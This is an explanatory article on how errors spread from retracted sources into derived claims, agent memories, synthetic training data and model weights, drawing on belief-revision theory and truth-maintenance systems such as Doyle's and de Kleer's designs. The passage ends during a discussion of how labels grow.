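# Tracing and retracting errors in AI-derived reasoning and model weights

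## How an error outlives its source

People and software base new statements on old ones. A review article draws on clinical trials, a chatbot's answer draws on web pages, and an AI model is trained on millions of texts. When a source turns out to be wrong, its publisher can withdraw it, but the statements based on it stay in circulation until somebody finds them and decides what to do about each one.

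Here, a *source* is any item that comes from outside, such as a paper, a record, a dataset entry or a training document. *Retraction* means withdrawing a source or claim because nobody should rely on it any longer, whether or not its text stays available. A *derived item* is anything that people or programs produce from sources, directly or through intermediate steps, and its *provenance* is the record of what it came from and how. The *cascade* of a retracted source is the set of all derived items reachable from it through dependency links.

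### How text gets into an AI system

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It acquires this ability in *training*, when an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's *weights* to reduce the error. The weights are numbers that set the strengths of the model's internal connections, and they determine how it turns any later input into output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first long stage of training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a narrower dataset for a particular purpose.

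Some of this data is *synthetic*, meaning that a program wrote it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a strong model expands a small stock of real "seed" data into a large pool of artificial examples. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" to pass on the teacher's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

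Text can also reach a model without changing its weights. In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and adds the best matches to the model's input. An *agent*, a model that uses tools to act over many steps, often also has a *memory*, which consists of files that persist between sessions. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries of earlier work, saved tool outputs, and procedures for the agent to reuse among the contents of such memories.

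Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s. Digitisation software had joined "vegetative" from one column of print to "electron" from the next. Decades later the term turned up in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers. The researchers gave several language models snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From these results and what they knew of each model's training data, they concluded that the models most likely learned the term from Common Crawl, a huge collection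 of web pages. This is a good inference, but nobody could check it by looking inside GPT-3 for the page from which it had learned the term.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, three clinical trials, A, B and C, tested the same drug. Trial A was large enough to establish on its own that the drug lowers mortality (claim Z). Trials B and C were smaller and establish Z only together. A *support set* is a group of sources that together suffice for a derived item, so Z has two support sets, {A} and {B, C}.

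An AI assistant reads claim Z and saves it to memory as note N. A developer uses a program to turn N into a synthetic training question, Q, with its answer. The developer trains model M1 on Q and much other data, and another company distils M1 into a smaller model, M2. The journal then retracts trial A.

The link from A to Z is easy to trace because Z appears in a review article that cites all three trials, and a public database of retractions will soon list A. But a reader can't tell from the citations whether Z depends on all three trials or whether any one of them would be enough to support it.

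*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of three off-the-shelf kinds of agent memory: a running summary, a store of extracted facts, and a plain search over past exchanges. Each lost the source behind a stored conclusion in a different way, although a small model wrote these memories and a stronger one might have kept more. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that even a surviving reference can identify related evidence without showing how a summary depends on that evidence.

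So N may be a single sentence about a drug that doesn't mention trial A, while the retraction notice mentions trial A but no notes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. Their agents published software packages and similar objects, and remembered which ones had passed a check. In simulated conversations, a user would mention that a component had failed, such as a signing key its owner had revoked, without listing what relied on it. An agent that stored its memories as separate facts still published 62% of the objects that depended on a failed component, each time relying on a record that was accurate when written. The share was 55% for objects one step from the failure and 71% for those three or more steps away.

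Q is even further from the source. It might read "Does this drug lower mortality?" with the answer "Yes". A person can trace Q back to N if the developer logged which note produced which question. Without that log, Q is an unsourced assertion among thousands of others.

M1 may also have been trained on trial A directly. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample of these, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. (Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for such measurements, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying.) A developer who deletes Q from the training data could therefore leave A in place.

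The readable links end at M1. Training on Q changes a great many weights slightly, and the model uses the same weights for everything else it has learned. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), which found that chatbots seldom recognise a retracted paper, describes models as learning associations from repeated exposure. Researchers can sometimes locate a particular fact inside a network, but this doesn't tell them where the fact came from. Even when a model can recite a passage word for word, its weights have no field recording the source. If the developer kept the training data, it shows what the model was trained on but not how each item affected the model.

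M2's makers may have no such list. They trained M2 on M1's answers and may never have seen A, Z, N or Q. If M1's weights were public, its developer cannot recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no way to roll back all the copies others have downloaded.

### Retraction, correction and change

Medical journals usually decide whether an error calls for correction or retraction by following *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An error of fact that doesn't change the conclusions needs a published correction and a new version of the article. An error that invalidates the results may require retraction. If the mistake was honest and the underlying science seems valid, the journal can retract the article and republish a changed version that has passed further review. Findings that are debated or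 superseded by later research do not count as errors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) likewise regards retraction as unusual when the main findings are still reliable and a correction would be enough.

Suppose trial A had only misprinted a dose. The journal would correct the figure and Z would be unaffected, but any derived item that repeats the dose would need the same correction. Such corrections can also fail to reach later copies. In a dataset of European Union law for training models, Gracia found that 1,989 of 2,082 officially corrected passages were still in their uncorrected form. The French text of one directive, which is still in force, required records to be kept for "at least one year" when it should have said two.

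A retraction does not show that a claim is false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, the notices cite plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised result can be true. The retraction of A removes one reason to believe that the drug lowers mortality, but it is not evidence that the drug does not lower it.

A fact that was once true but has since changed needs another kind of treatment. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moved from port 8000 to port 8080 in a migration. The old record was correct until the migration, so it needs an end date. Advice can also become outdated. In *TRACE* (2026), a travel recommendation for a destination the user has since dropped remains historically correct but no longer applies. Trial A was never sound, so adding an end date would not correct it.

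Software has trouble telling contradictions from restatements. Changing one number is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence, and in the port study contradictions were on average closer in wording to the original record than restatements were. No similarity threshold identified contradictions with a precision above 0.67. Two records may also conflict because their contexts differ, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes. Where the evidence does not resolve the conflict, keeping both records with their sources may be better than forcing an update.

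### The work after a retraction

Somebody first has to learn of the error, and journals sometimes take years even to begin an investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE therefore recommends an interim "expression of concern" when an inquiry will take several months. An AI system depends on such labels more than an expert reader does. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because the wording alone did not reveal which version was in force. Adding each version's date and a label marking the correction made the question easy, and the four larger models then chose correctly in 99–100% of cases.

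*Tracing forwards* starts from the bad source and looks for everything in its cascade, here Z, N, Q, M1 and M2. Zhao and colleagues tested six existing agent memory systems after deletions, corrections and changes of software interface, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available for use. Their own method reduced this to zero, provided the provenance was complete. In the invented example, the provenance is incomplete.

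*Tracing backwards* starts from a bad output, such as M2's statement to a doctor that the drug lowers mortality, and looks for its source. The search for the origin of "vegetative electron microscopy" was a trace of this kind. Even with perfect records, there can be several answers, because M2's statement might depend partly on A, on B and C, or on all three, and "depends on" has more than one meaning.

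An item in the cascade should be removed only if every one of its support sets contains a retracted source. *Under-retraction* leaves an item in use after it has lost its support, while *over-retraction* removes an item that other sources still support. With A gone, the set {B, C} is intact, so Z stands, and deleting Z and note N would be over-retraction. If the journal that published C now retracts it as well, both support sets are broken, because B alone is not enough to support Z. Leaving N in the assistant's memory would then be under-retraction. *RECON* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, includes the problem of determining which conclusions break after an invalidation and which survive through independent support.

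Deleting too little and deleting too much both have measurable effects. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model build a web of linked facts from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them real retractions. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of test searches returned invalid material near the top of the results. Deleting only the facts that came directly from the retracted papers, the common practice, lowered this to 28.0%, because conclusions and summaries derived from those facts remained. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues tried discarding every stored verdict whenever anything failed. This was as safe as discarding only the verdicts that depended on the failure, but the agents had to run 32% more checks. A crude filter can do worse, since removing every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the article that explains the mistake.

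The judgement has a further difficulty, which Choudhary illustrates with a student who claims that wolves live in a certain city and cites two books, either of which would be enough to support the claim. One book proves to be a fabrication. The teacher takes it away and has the student write the passage again on five different days, using only the other book. If the claim reappears each time, it has *liveness*, meaning that its maker would still produce it from what survives. But the student may simply remember the claim. It has *groundedness* if the remaining book supports it. In the same way, an assistant whose weights already hold Z might write note N again even after all three trials were gone.

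*Repairing* something that has lost its support can mean deleting it, recomputing it or having a model rewrite it from scratch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *MemShift* that detecting a problem and fixing it are separate tasks. They tested memory systems holding facts that a model had inferred from a person's records, such as who counted as an important contact, and then changed the definition of "important". One system never detected the change and answered 7.5% of the affected items correctly. Another detected nearly every change and had a small model recompute the value, but answered only 6.7% correctly. Stronger models were much better at recomputing values when given all the relevant records. The order of repairs also matters, because rewriting Q from an unrepaired N restores the error.

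Finally, people may have already relied on the error. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal assistant that tells a client, in good faith, that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, and then learns that it is 15. The paper proves that, in its formal model, a duty of honesty that applies only at the moment of speaking never obliges the assistant to go back to the client. It adds a persistent duty not to leave someone believing what the speaker no longer believes. A theory that weighs only consequences also requires the correction, but only until the deadline passes and a correction can no longer prevent the harm. In the drug example, the persistent duty does not require the assistant to retract Z while B and C still support it, but it does apply if the assistant told a doctor that trial A had proved the point. Reaching that doctor requires a record of who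 received the answer, which M2's makers may not have because the model runs on other people's computers.

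## What it means for a conclusion to depend on a source

When a journal retracts trial A, the question "what depends on A?" can mean several things, because an item, such as note N, can be related to its sources in four ways. Here, the item's *maker* is the person or program that produced it.

- *Recorded dependence*: the item's text, or a log, names the source.
- *Causal dependence*: the maker produced the item with the source available, and would not have produced it if that one source had been missing.
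- *Liveness*: the maker would still produce the item from the surviving sources.
- *Groundedness*: the surviving sources support the item, because at least one of its true support sets contains no retracted source.

Anyone with the log can check recorded dependence. Causal dependence and liveness concern what the maker would do in a situation that didn't arise, and because a language model seldom writes the same thing twice, both are expressed as frequencies. Choudhary defines liveness relative to a particular maker, so a note can be live for one model but not for another. Groundedness is a relation between the item and the evidence, so someone has to read both to judge it.

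Which relation matters depends on the purpose. Choudhary considers liveness the right standard for maintaining a store of machine-made facts, because it describes the store the program would have built without the bad source. A legal duty to erase someone's data calls for groundedness. So does a doctor's decision about a drug, because the doctor needs evidence, not what a model would write.

### Five hard cases

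In each case below, a journal retracts source S, and T is another source that remains sound.

| Case | Does the record name S? | Was S necessary? | Would the maker still produce the item? | Do the surviving sources support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T each suffice, and the item cites both | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The item rests on T and cites S out of courtesy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The item rests only on S and doesn't cite it | No | Yes | No | No |
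| The item is true, but its only support, S, was a fabrication | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The item cites only S, but the model's weights already held the claim | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Two sufficient sources and a courtesy citation give the same four answers, but their support sets differ. They are {S} and {T} in the first case and only {T} in the second. If the journal had retracted T instead of S, only the item with the courtesy citation would have lost its support. Claim Z would also survive the loss of any single trial, so a program that looked only for necessary sources would report that Z depends on nothing.

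At least in software, it is common to cite sources that a conclusion doesn't depend on and to leave out some that it does. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer studied the records in which programmers write down design decisions (*Premise Recovery in Software Design*, 2026). They call an earlier decision a *premise* of a later one if reversing it would force a review of the later one. Two AI models labelled the records. Of 60 references to earlier decisions, only 34 pointed to a premise. In a separate sample of 58 premises, 16 were not mentioned in the later decision's record. For example, one British government publishing tool saves every revision of a document to its own database. This depends on an earlier decision to have a local datastore, which the record never mentions.

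The count of 16 is uncertain. There may be more, because the labelling models were told to leave out doubtful cases, but four of the 16 disappeared when the researchers removed one worked example from the instructions and repeated the labelling. An open-weight model that reasoned before answering found about 94% of the unmentioned premises, but 38% of all its suggestions were wrong. That may be accurate enough for a list of things to check but not for automatic deletion, and a review may find that the later decision still stands anyway.

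A claim can be true without being grounded in evidence. Suppose the drug does lower mortality, but the only evidence is trial A, whose data were invented. Nobody then has a reason to believe the claim, even though it is true. Leaving it in use is still under-retraction, because readers can't tell it from a false claim that also rests on invented data.

The hardest case is a model that already encodes the claim, because running it again seems to confirm the claim. But the model may have learned the claim from a copy of S in its training data. In that case, removing S from the input changes nothing, while removing it from the training data as well might change the answer. A statement about causal dependence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the source is removed from.

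A claim can also be grounded without being live. Trials B and C together support Z, but a model that reads them one at a time may never combine them. If it doesn't, a clean-up that relied on liveness would delete Z even though it is sound.

### Whether to keep reasons at all

All this assumes that somebody should keep track of why an item is there. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about that assumption since the 1980s. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, sets out the two positions. On the *foundations* view, a reasoner should hold a derived belief only if at least one non-circular argument leads to it from basic beliefs. The reasoner keeps the belief until its last independent justification is gone, which is the rule for support sets. On the *coherence* view, a reasoner holds a belief as long as it fits with the others, whatever its origin, and changes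 as few beliefs as possible when it has to revise them.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in *Change in View* (1986), partly by appealing to the limits of memory. The foundations view requires people to give up a belief when they no longer have reasons for it, so they would have to remember the reasons for every belief, including the original perceptions and all the steps in between. People can't store or retrieve that much, and they should save room for what is important. Harman concluded that the foundations view is too hard to follow and that the coherence view, being easier, is the rational one. He also held that a person may go on accepting something unless there is a special reason not to.

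Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who worked on the logic of changing beliefs, argued in 1990 that keeping track of sources takes a great deal of effort and is seldom useful, because justifications are rarely withdrawn. He concluded that most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody kept records.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, grants that people cannot remember all the reasons for their beliefs but points out that computers can. A program that deletes a belief can follow pointers to the beliefs it supported and delete those too, unless they have independent support. Millgram also doubts that judging coherence is easier than tracking reasons. Whether a change makes a system of beliefs more coherent depends on distant parts of the system. If coherence includes the total support that one belief gives another along every path between them, no known method of calculating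 it stays practical as the network grows. This objection is conditional because Harman never defined coherence exactly.

Millgram also denies that the difficulty of one method makes its rival rational. He suggests that difficulty is a sensible argument for someone designing a machine, but not for someone who is the machine. The developer of an AI agent is designing a machine, so it is fair for them to consider difficulty, which favours keeping reasons wherever the software can record them. Once a model had written down the support sets for a store of 24,381 items, Choudhary's program took between 1 and 21 milliseconds to work through a withdrawal, though this timing doesn't show whether the model wrote them down correctly. Withdrawals may well be rare, as Gärdenfors holds, but a single one can still do harm when many later items rest on the same source.

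### Removing a belief without its reasons

The AGM theory, published in 1985 and named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson, gives the coherence view an exact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains it. A *belief set* K is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes the sentence p. It takes all the subsets of K that are as large as possible without implying p, selects the best of them, and keeps the sentences that the selected subsets share.

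"Best" can come from a ranking called *epistemic entrenchment*. A belief in a law of nature, for example, would normally rank above a belief in a single fact, because it explains more. The contractions that this procedure can produce are exactly those that satisfy six postulates:

- *Closure*: the result contains all its own logical consequences.
- *Success*: the result doesn't imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
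- *Inclusion*: contraction adds nothing to K.
- *Vacuity*: if K didn't imply p, nothing changes.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment.
- *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, where "+ p" means adding p and whatever then follows. Putting p back restores every original belief.

Recovery is the disputed postulate. In the standard counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any child. Later, a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

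This happens because a conditional survives the contraction. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to the material conditional "if she had a child, she had a son". This conditional doesn't help prove that she had a child, so contraction keeps it. When the reader learns from the reliable source that she had a child, the conditional leads the reader to conclude again that she had a son. But the reader had accepted the conditional only because of the novel. A system that stored its reasons would have discarded the conditional along with the belief that she had a son. AGM contraction keeps the conditional, so in the terms used here it under-retracts.

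*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends the postulate for cases in which the removal and the return come from the same source. If a journal retracted trial A through a clerical mistake and then reinstated it, everything based on A should come back, but if a new trial establishes Z, only Z should. The proposal is sensible, but nobody can apply it to a belief set because a belief set doesn't record where its sentences came from.

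A *belief base* avoids this problem by storing only selected sentences and working out their consequences when needed. If the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", contraction removes both, and nothing restores them because the conditional was never stored as a separate sentence. For full belief sets, the July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed finding a plausible contraction without recovery as an open problem. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, removes too much. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, at least one of the two beliefs can't be given up without losing the other.

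Contraction also differs from retraction because it begins with a sentence that the reasoner has already decided to give up. A journal's retraction notice for trial A only identifies a source, and the reasoner must still work out whether to give up Z.

### Doyle's reply

Doyle, who had built an early program for recording reasons, argued in 1992 that the two views were closer than their defenders supposed. "Conservatism" can mean that beliefs persist until challenged, and a foundations system can allow for this by counting the absence of a direct challenge as a reason to hold a belief. It can also mean changing no more than necessary, which Doyle's program already tried to do after every update.

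Gärdenfors also had not compared how much computing time the two approaches need. When every reason lists only beliefs that must be present, updating takes at worst time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs. Using a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time. Updating can also take exponential time when reasons require some other belief to be *absent*, so the advantage of recording reasons is clearest when the records are simple. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that exact revision under AGM, a coherence theory, is intractable in the worst case and that the approximations programmers use instead may lose the theory's guarantees.

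Gärdenfors also argued that the ranking makes a separate list of reasons unnecessary. Suppose a reasoner believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. The reasoner then gives up the belief that it is raining. If rain was Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, the ranking places "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" above "it is raining or Oscar has his hat on", and the reasoner also gives up the belief that he is wearing it. If Oscar wears the hat in any weather, the order is reversed and the reasoner keeps that belief. It therefore seems possible to infer reasons from the ranking, by counting one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first also removes the second.

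Doyle objects that this definition works only when a conclusion has a single reason. When two independent beliefs each support a conclusion, giving up either one leaves the conclusion in place, so neither counts as a reason for it. Causal dependence fails in the same way for claim Z. The definition can also be circular, with each of three beliefs counting as a reason for the next, so it doesn't identify where the support begins.

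*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two theories mathematically equivalent, but the proof can't give a particular system reasons it never stored. The people who built working systems seem to have taken little from the coherence theorists anyway. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, observed that the two literatures hardly cited each other. Shapiro knew of no working program that followed the coherence theorists' advice to drop the belief whose removal would mean giving up the fewest others.

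The most useful point in Doyle's reply is that a system can record its reasons without always having to act on them. It can store the reasons for its beliefs and consult them only when that is worth the effort. It doesn't have to drop a belief as soon as its records show that the support is gone, but it can use them to find out which beliefs are in question.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

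People often don't drop such beliefs either, and critics of the foundations view have used this against it. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The task was to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, a result they had chosen at random beforehand. They then explained that the score had nothing to do with her performance. In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the explanation.

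After this standard debriefing, both participants and observers still tended to judge the participant's ability in line with the false score. A fuller debriefing, which also described how such impressions persist, generally removed the participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Random assignment makes the causal dependence unusually clear here, since the score was the only systematic difference between the groups. After the debriefing, participants still held the beliefs but had lost the evidence that first led to them. Ross and colleagues discuss biased explanation as a possible mechanism. A participant who believes she has succeeded may think of other occasions on which she read people well. Those memories are real, and nothing in the debriefing discredits them, but she selected them because of the false score. The counterpart in an AI system would be an agent that wrote several supporting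 notes while it still trusted trial A.

Psychologists have since found a similar pattern with corrected news and other information, which they call the *continued influence effect*. People who remember the correction may still use the original report when they explain what happened.

Harman took findings of this kind to show that people don't keep track of what justifies what, and so can't tell when new evidence undermines an old belief. But the fuller debriefing succeeded, which suggests that people can sometimes let go of a belief once they understand why it persists. As Doyle replied, a description of human habits also doesn't settle how to build a tool. People might well prefer a system that reasons differently from them if it gives them better results.

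### Which view a set of weights resembles

A language model's weights keep no record of sources and look much more like the coherence theorist's reasoner. A claim persists until further training disturbs it. Training also adjusts the weights in small steps, which somewhat resembles changing as little as possible.

The resemblance is limited. A coherence theorist wants beliefs to be consistent and to support one another, and Hansson, in *Coherentist Contraction*, requires that a coherent state remain coherent after a belief is removed. His example is a man who believes that he posted a letter and that a colleague abroad has read it. Giving up only the first belief would be a small change, but it would leave him with an odd set of beliefs. Ordinary language-model training rewards predicting text and does not require coherence, so a model trained on both a claim and its denial may produce either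 one, depending on how a user words the question.

On Harman's account, someone who learns that the only trial behind a belief was fabricated has a special reason to stop believing it. M1's weights, by contrast, don't change when the journal publishes its retraction notice. If the developer later trains M1 on the notice, the model may learn to say that trial A was retracted but still answer that the drug lowers mortality.

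A researcher might still be able to recover reasons from the weights indirectly, much as Gärdenfors hoped to recover them from a ranking, by removing one training document, retraining the model and seeing which answers change. Doyle's objection applies to this test too. If fifty documents state that the drug lowers mortality, removing any one of them may leave M1's answer unchanged, even though the model learned it only from those fifty.

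## Truth-maintenance systems

A truth-maintenance system is a program that stores the reasons for another program's conclusions and uses them to work out which conclusions are still supported after a change. It puts the foundations view into practice. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) presented the classic design, and Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) proposed a different one. In both, a separate *problem solver* does the reasoning and reports each step. The truth-maintenance system treats each statement it receives as a symbol, without interpreting it, and keeps track of which symbols follow from which.

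Almeida and Casals argue that developers can still learn from programs of this period because their builders cared about running time and handling changes one at a time.

### Doyle's system

Every statement has a *node*, and every reason for the statement is a *justification* with two lists. A justification holds when every node on its *in-list* is *in* and every node on its *out-list* is *out*. A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds, and out otherwise.

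In one of Doyle's examples, a program assumes that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless it has a reason not to. The table extends the example with a room and a chairperson who may be away. Nodes 4 and 5 have no justification until the chairperson reports the trip and its cancellation.

| Node | In-list | Out-list | At first | Chair reports a trip | Chair cancels the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
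| 1. The meeting is on Wednesday | none | 2 | in | out | in |
| 2. The meeting is not on Wednesday | 4 | none | out | in | out |
| 3. The team needs a room on Wednesday | 1 | none | in | out | in |
| 4. The chair is away on Wednesday | none | 5 | out | in | out |
| 5. The trip is off | none | none | out | out | in |

Node 1 starts "in" because its in-list is empty and node 2 is "out". The chair's report brings node 4 "in" and then node 2, which puts node 1 "out" and therefore node 3 as well. After the cancellation, nobody has to enter the Wednesday assumption again, because its justification stayed in the record.

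A node is "in" when the program has a valid reason for it and "out" when it has none, whether or not the statement is true. A statement and its negation can therefore both be out.

Claim Z has two justifications, one with trial A in its in-list and one with trials B and C. For every node that is in, the system picks one justification as the current support. Suppose that it has picked the one with A. When the journal retracts A, the system does the following:

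1. It collects A and every node that currently rests on it, directly or indirectly. Here these are Z, note N and training question Q.
2. It sets all their labels to "unknown".
3. It looks for labels that the remaining nodes settle. A has no valid justification, so it is out. B and C are in, so Z is in again, with B and C as its new current support.
4. It passes each result on, which brings N and Q back in.

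If B and C had been the current support, the system would not have touched Z at all.

Out-lists can make relabelling much harder. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, gives a precise version of Doyle's informal algorithm and an example with three statements. Statement a holds if b does, b holds unless c does, and c holds unless a does. Two labellings satisfy every justification, one with a and b in and the other with only c in, so the program has to choose between them. Deciding whether any acceptable labelling exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

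Sometimes no labelling satisfies every rule. Suppose, for example, a meeting is on Wednesday unless the room is taken that day, and the meeting itself takes the room. The algorithm can keep relabelling these two nodes forever.

The system must also reject circular support. An AI agent might derive note N from claim Z and later cite N as evidence for Z. After all three trials are retracted, Z and N would still be in each other's in-lists, so each could keep the other in. Doyle's system therefore requires *well-founded* support, which means that the nodes that are in can be ordered so that each one's supporting justification uses only earlier nodes. No such order exists for Z and N alone, so both go out.

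Beck notes that Doyle provided no explicit way to remove a justification. Node 5 shows a workaround, which is to put an exception in the out-list beforehand and bring it in to disable the justification. Reactivating the justification then requires a modified copy with a new exception, so the record grows each time. Beck adds a removal procedure that follows the same relabelling steps.

### From a contradiction back to its assumptions

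The stored reasons also let a program trace backwards from a contradiction. The older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, whether or not that choice contributed to the contradiction.

De Kleer uses a small puzzle to measure the work that chronological backtracking wastes. Three variables, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires a long calculation. The result for y must differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 long calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, of which eight are unnecessary. For example, it finds that y = 0 and z = 0 clash while x is 0, then tries the same pair again when x is 1.

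*Dependency-directed backtracking* instead traces a contradiction through its current supports to the *assumptions* behind it, which are the nodes whose current justification has a non-empty out-list. Suppose that a program has assumed, in order, that the meeting is on Wednesday, that it is in Room 5, and that Ann will bring lunch. When the program receives the information that Room 5 is closed on Wednesdays, the system traces the contradiction to the first two assumptions. It does not reach the lunch assumption, although that was the latest, because the contradiction does not depend on it.

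The system then picks one of the two as the culprit. If it picks Wednesday, it adds a justification for "the meeting is not on Wednesday" with "the meeting is in Room 5" in its in-list. This puts Wednesday out and removes the contradiction. If the meeting later moves to another room, the new justification no longer holds and Wednesday comes back in.

The contradiction shows only that the two assumptions can't both be true, so choosing which one to reject is a guess unless the program has other information. The added justifications can also produce a set of beliefs that the original reasons would not have allowed, a flaw that Beck identifies.

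### De Kleer's system

Doyle's system has only one set of labels at a time. A user can't compare a Wednesday meeting in Room 6 with a Thursday meeting in Room 5, because the program must first give up one plan to consider the other. De Kleer solved this by storing, for each node, every minimal set of assumptions from which it can be derived.

In this system, an *assumption* is a decision to take something as given, such as the decision to rely on trial A. An *environment* is a set of assumptions, and a node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction. A node's *label* is a set of environments with four properties:

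- *Consistent*: none of the environments is a nogood.
- *Sound*: the node follows from each of them.
- *Complete*: every consistent environment from which the node follows contains at least one of them.
- *Minimal*: none of them contains another.

The environments in a label are the node's support sets, as far as the recorded justifications go.

To compute a label, the system goes through each justification. It forms every combination of one environment from each premise's label and merges the environments in each combination. Trials A, B and C are assumptions, so their labels are {A}, {B} and {C}. The justification from A gives Z the environment {A}, and the justification from B and C gives it {B, C}. Z also follows from {A, B}, but minimality excludes this set because A alone is enough.

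Suppose also that trial C alone establishes that the drug is safe for children (claim Y), and that recommending it for children requires both Z and Y. Merging {A} with {C} gives {A, C}, and merging {B, C} with {C} gives {B, C}.

| Item | Label at first | After the retraction of A | After the retraction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Z | {A}, {B, C} | {B, C} | empty |
| Note N, derived from Z | {A}, {B, C} | {B, C} | empty |
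| Claim Y | {C} | {C} | {C} |
| Recommendation | {A, C}, {B, C} | {B, C} | empty |

To retract A, the problem solver marks {A} as a nogood, and the system deletes every environment that contains A. Every claim in the table remains. Retracting B as well leaves only claim Y. Trial C is still sound, but it isn't enough to support Z.

Nogoods are hard to undo because the system discards any larger nogoods that contain a newly recorded one. If the new nogood were withdrawn, the system would have to restore the discarded ones and recheck the labels. A user who wants to know what would survive a retraction can avoid this by leaving the labels unchanged and checking whether each one has an environment whose sources all survive. If the journal later reinstates A, the user includes A in the check again. Because labels record the sources, they also separate reinstating A from finding new evidence for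 Z, a distinction that is lost under the recovery postulate.

The system needs no special check for circular reasons. If Z supports N and N supports Z, an environment passed around the loop returns either unchanged or larger than one already in the label, so the system discards it. If no environment enters the loop from outside, both labels stay empty.

One of de Kleer's worked examples shows how a nogood affects a new label. With the assumptions numbered here from 1 to 5, one premise has the label {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and the other has {1, 3}, {4, 5}. Combining each set in the first label with each set in the second gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. If {1, 2, 5} is a nogood, the system removes {1, 2, 4, 5} because it contains that nogood. It also removes {1, 2, 3, 4} because it contains {1, 2, 3}. The new label is {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4, 5}.

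Nogoods can also help locate a fault. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) describes a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should output 6. The first adder adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second adds those of multipliers 2 and 3. Both adders should therefore output 12, but the first outputs 10.

Each assumption is that a particular part works. The prediction of 12 at the first adder relied on multiplier 1, multiplier 2 and that adder, so these three form a nogood and at least one of them is broken. The reading at the second adder was correct, so if that adder and multiplier 3 work, multiplier 2 must have output 6. Multiplier 1, multiplier 3 and the two adders therefore form another nogood. If only one part is broken, it must belong to both nogoods, which leaves multiplier 1 and the first adder.

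### Why labels grow

Merging environments in every combination can produce enormous labels. Suppose a review's conclusion needs ten facts, and each fact has its own two trials, either of which would establish it. There are only 20 trials, but the conclusion's label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With 20 facts and 40 trials, it contains more than a million.

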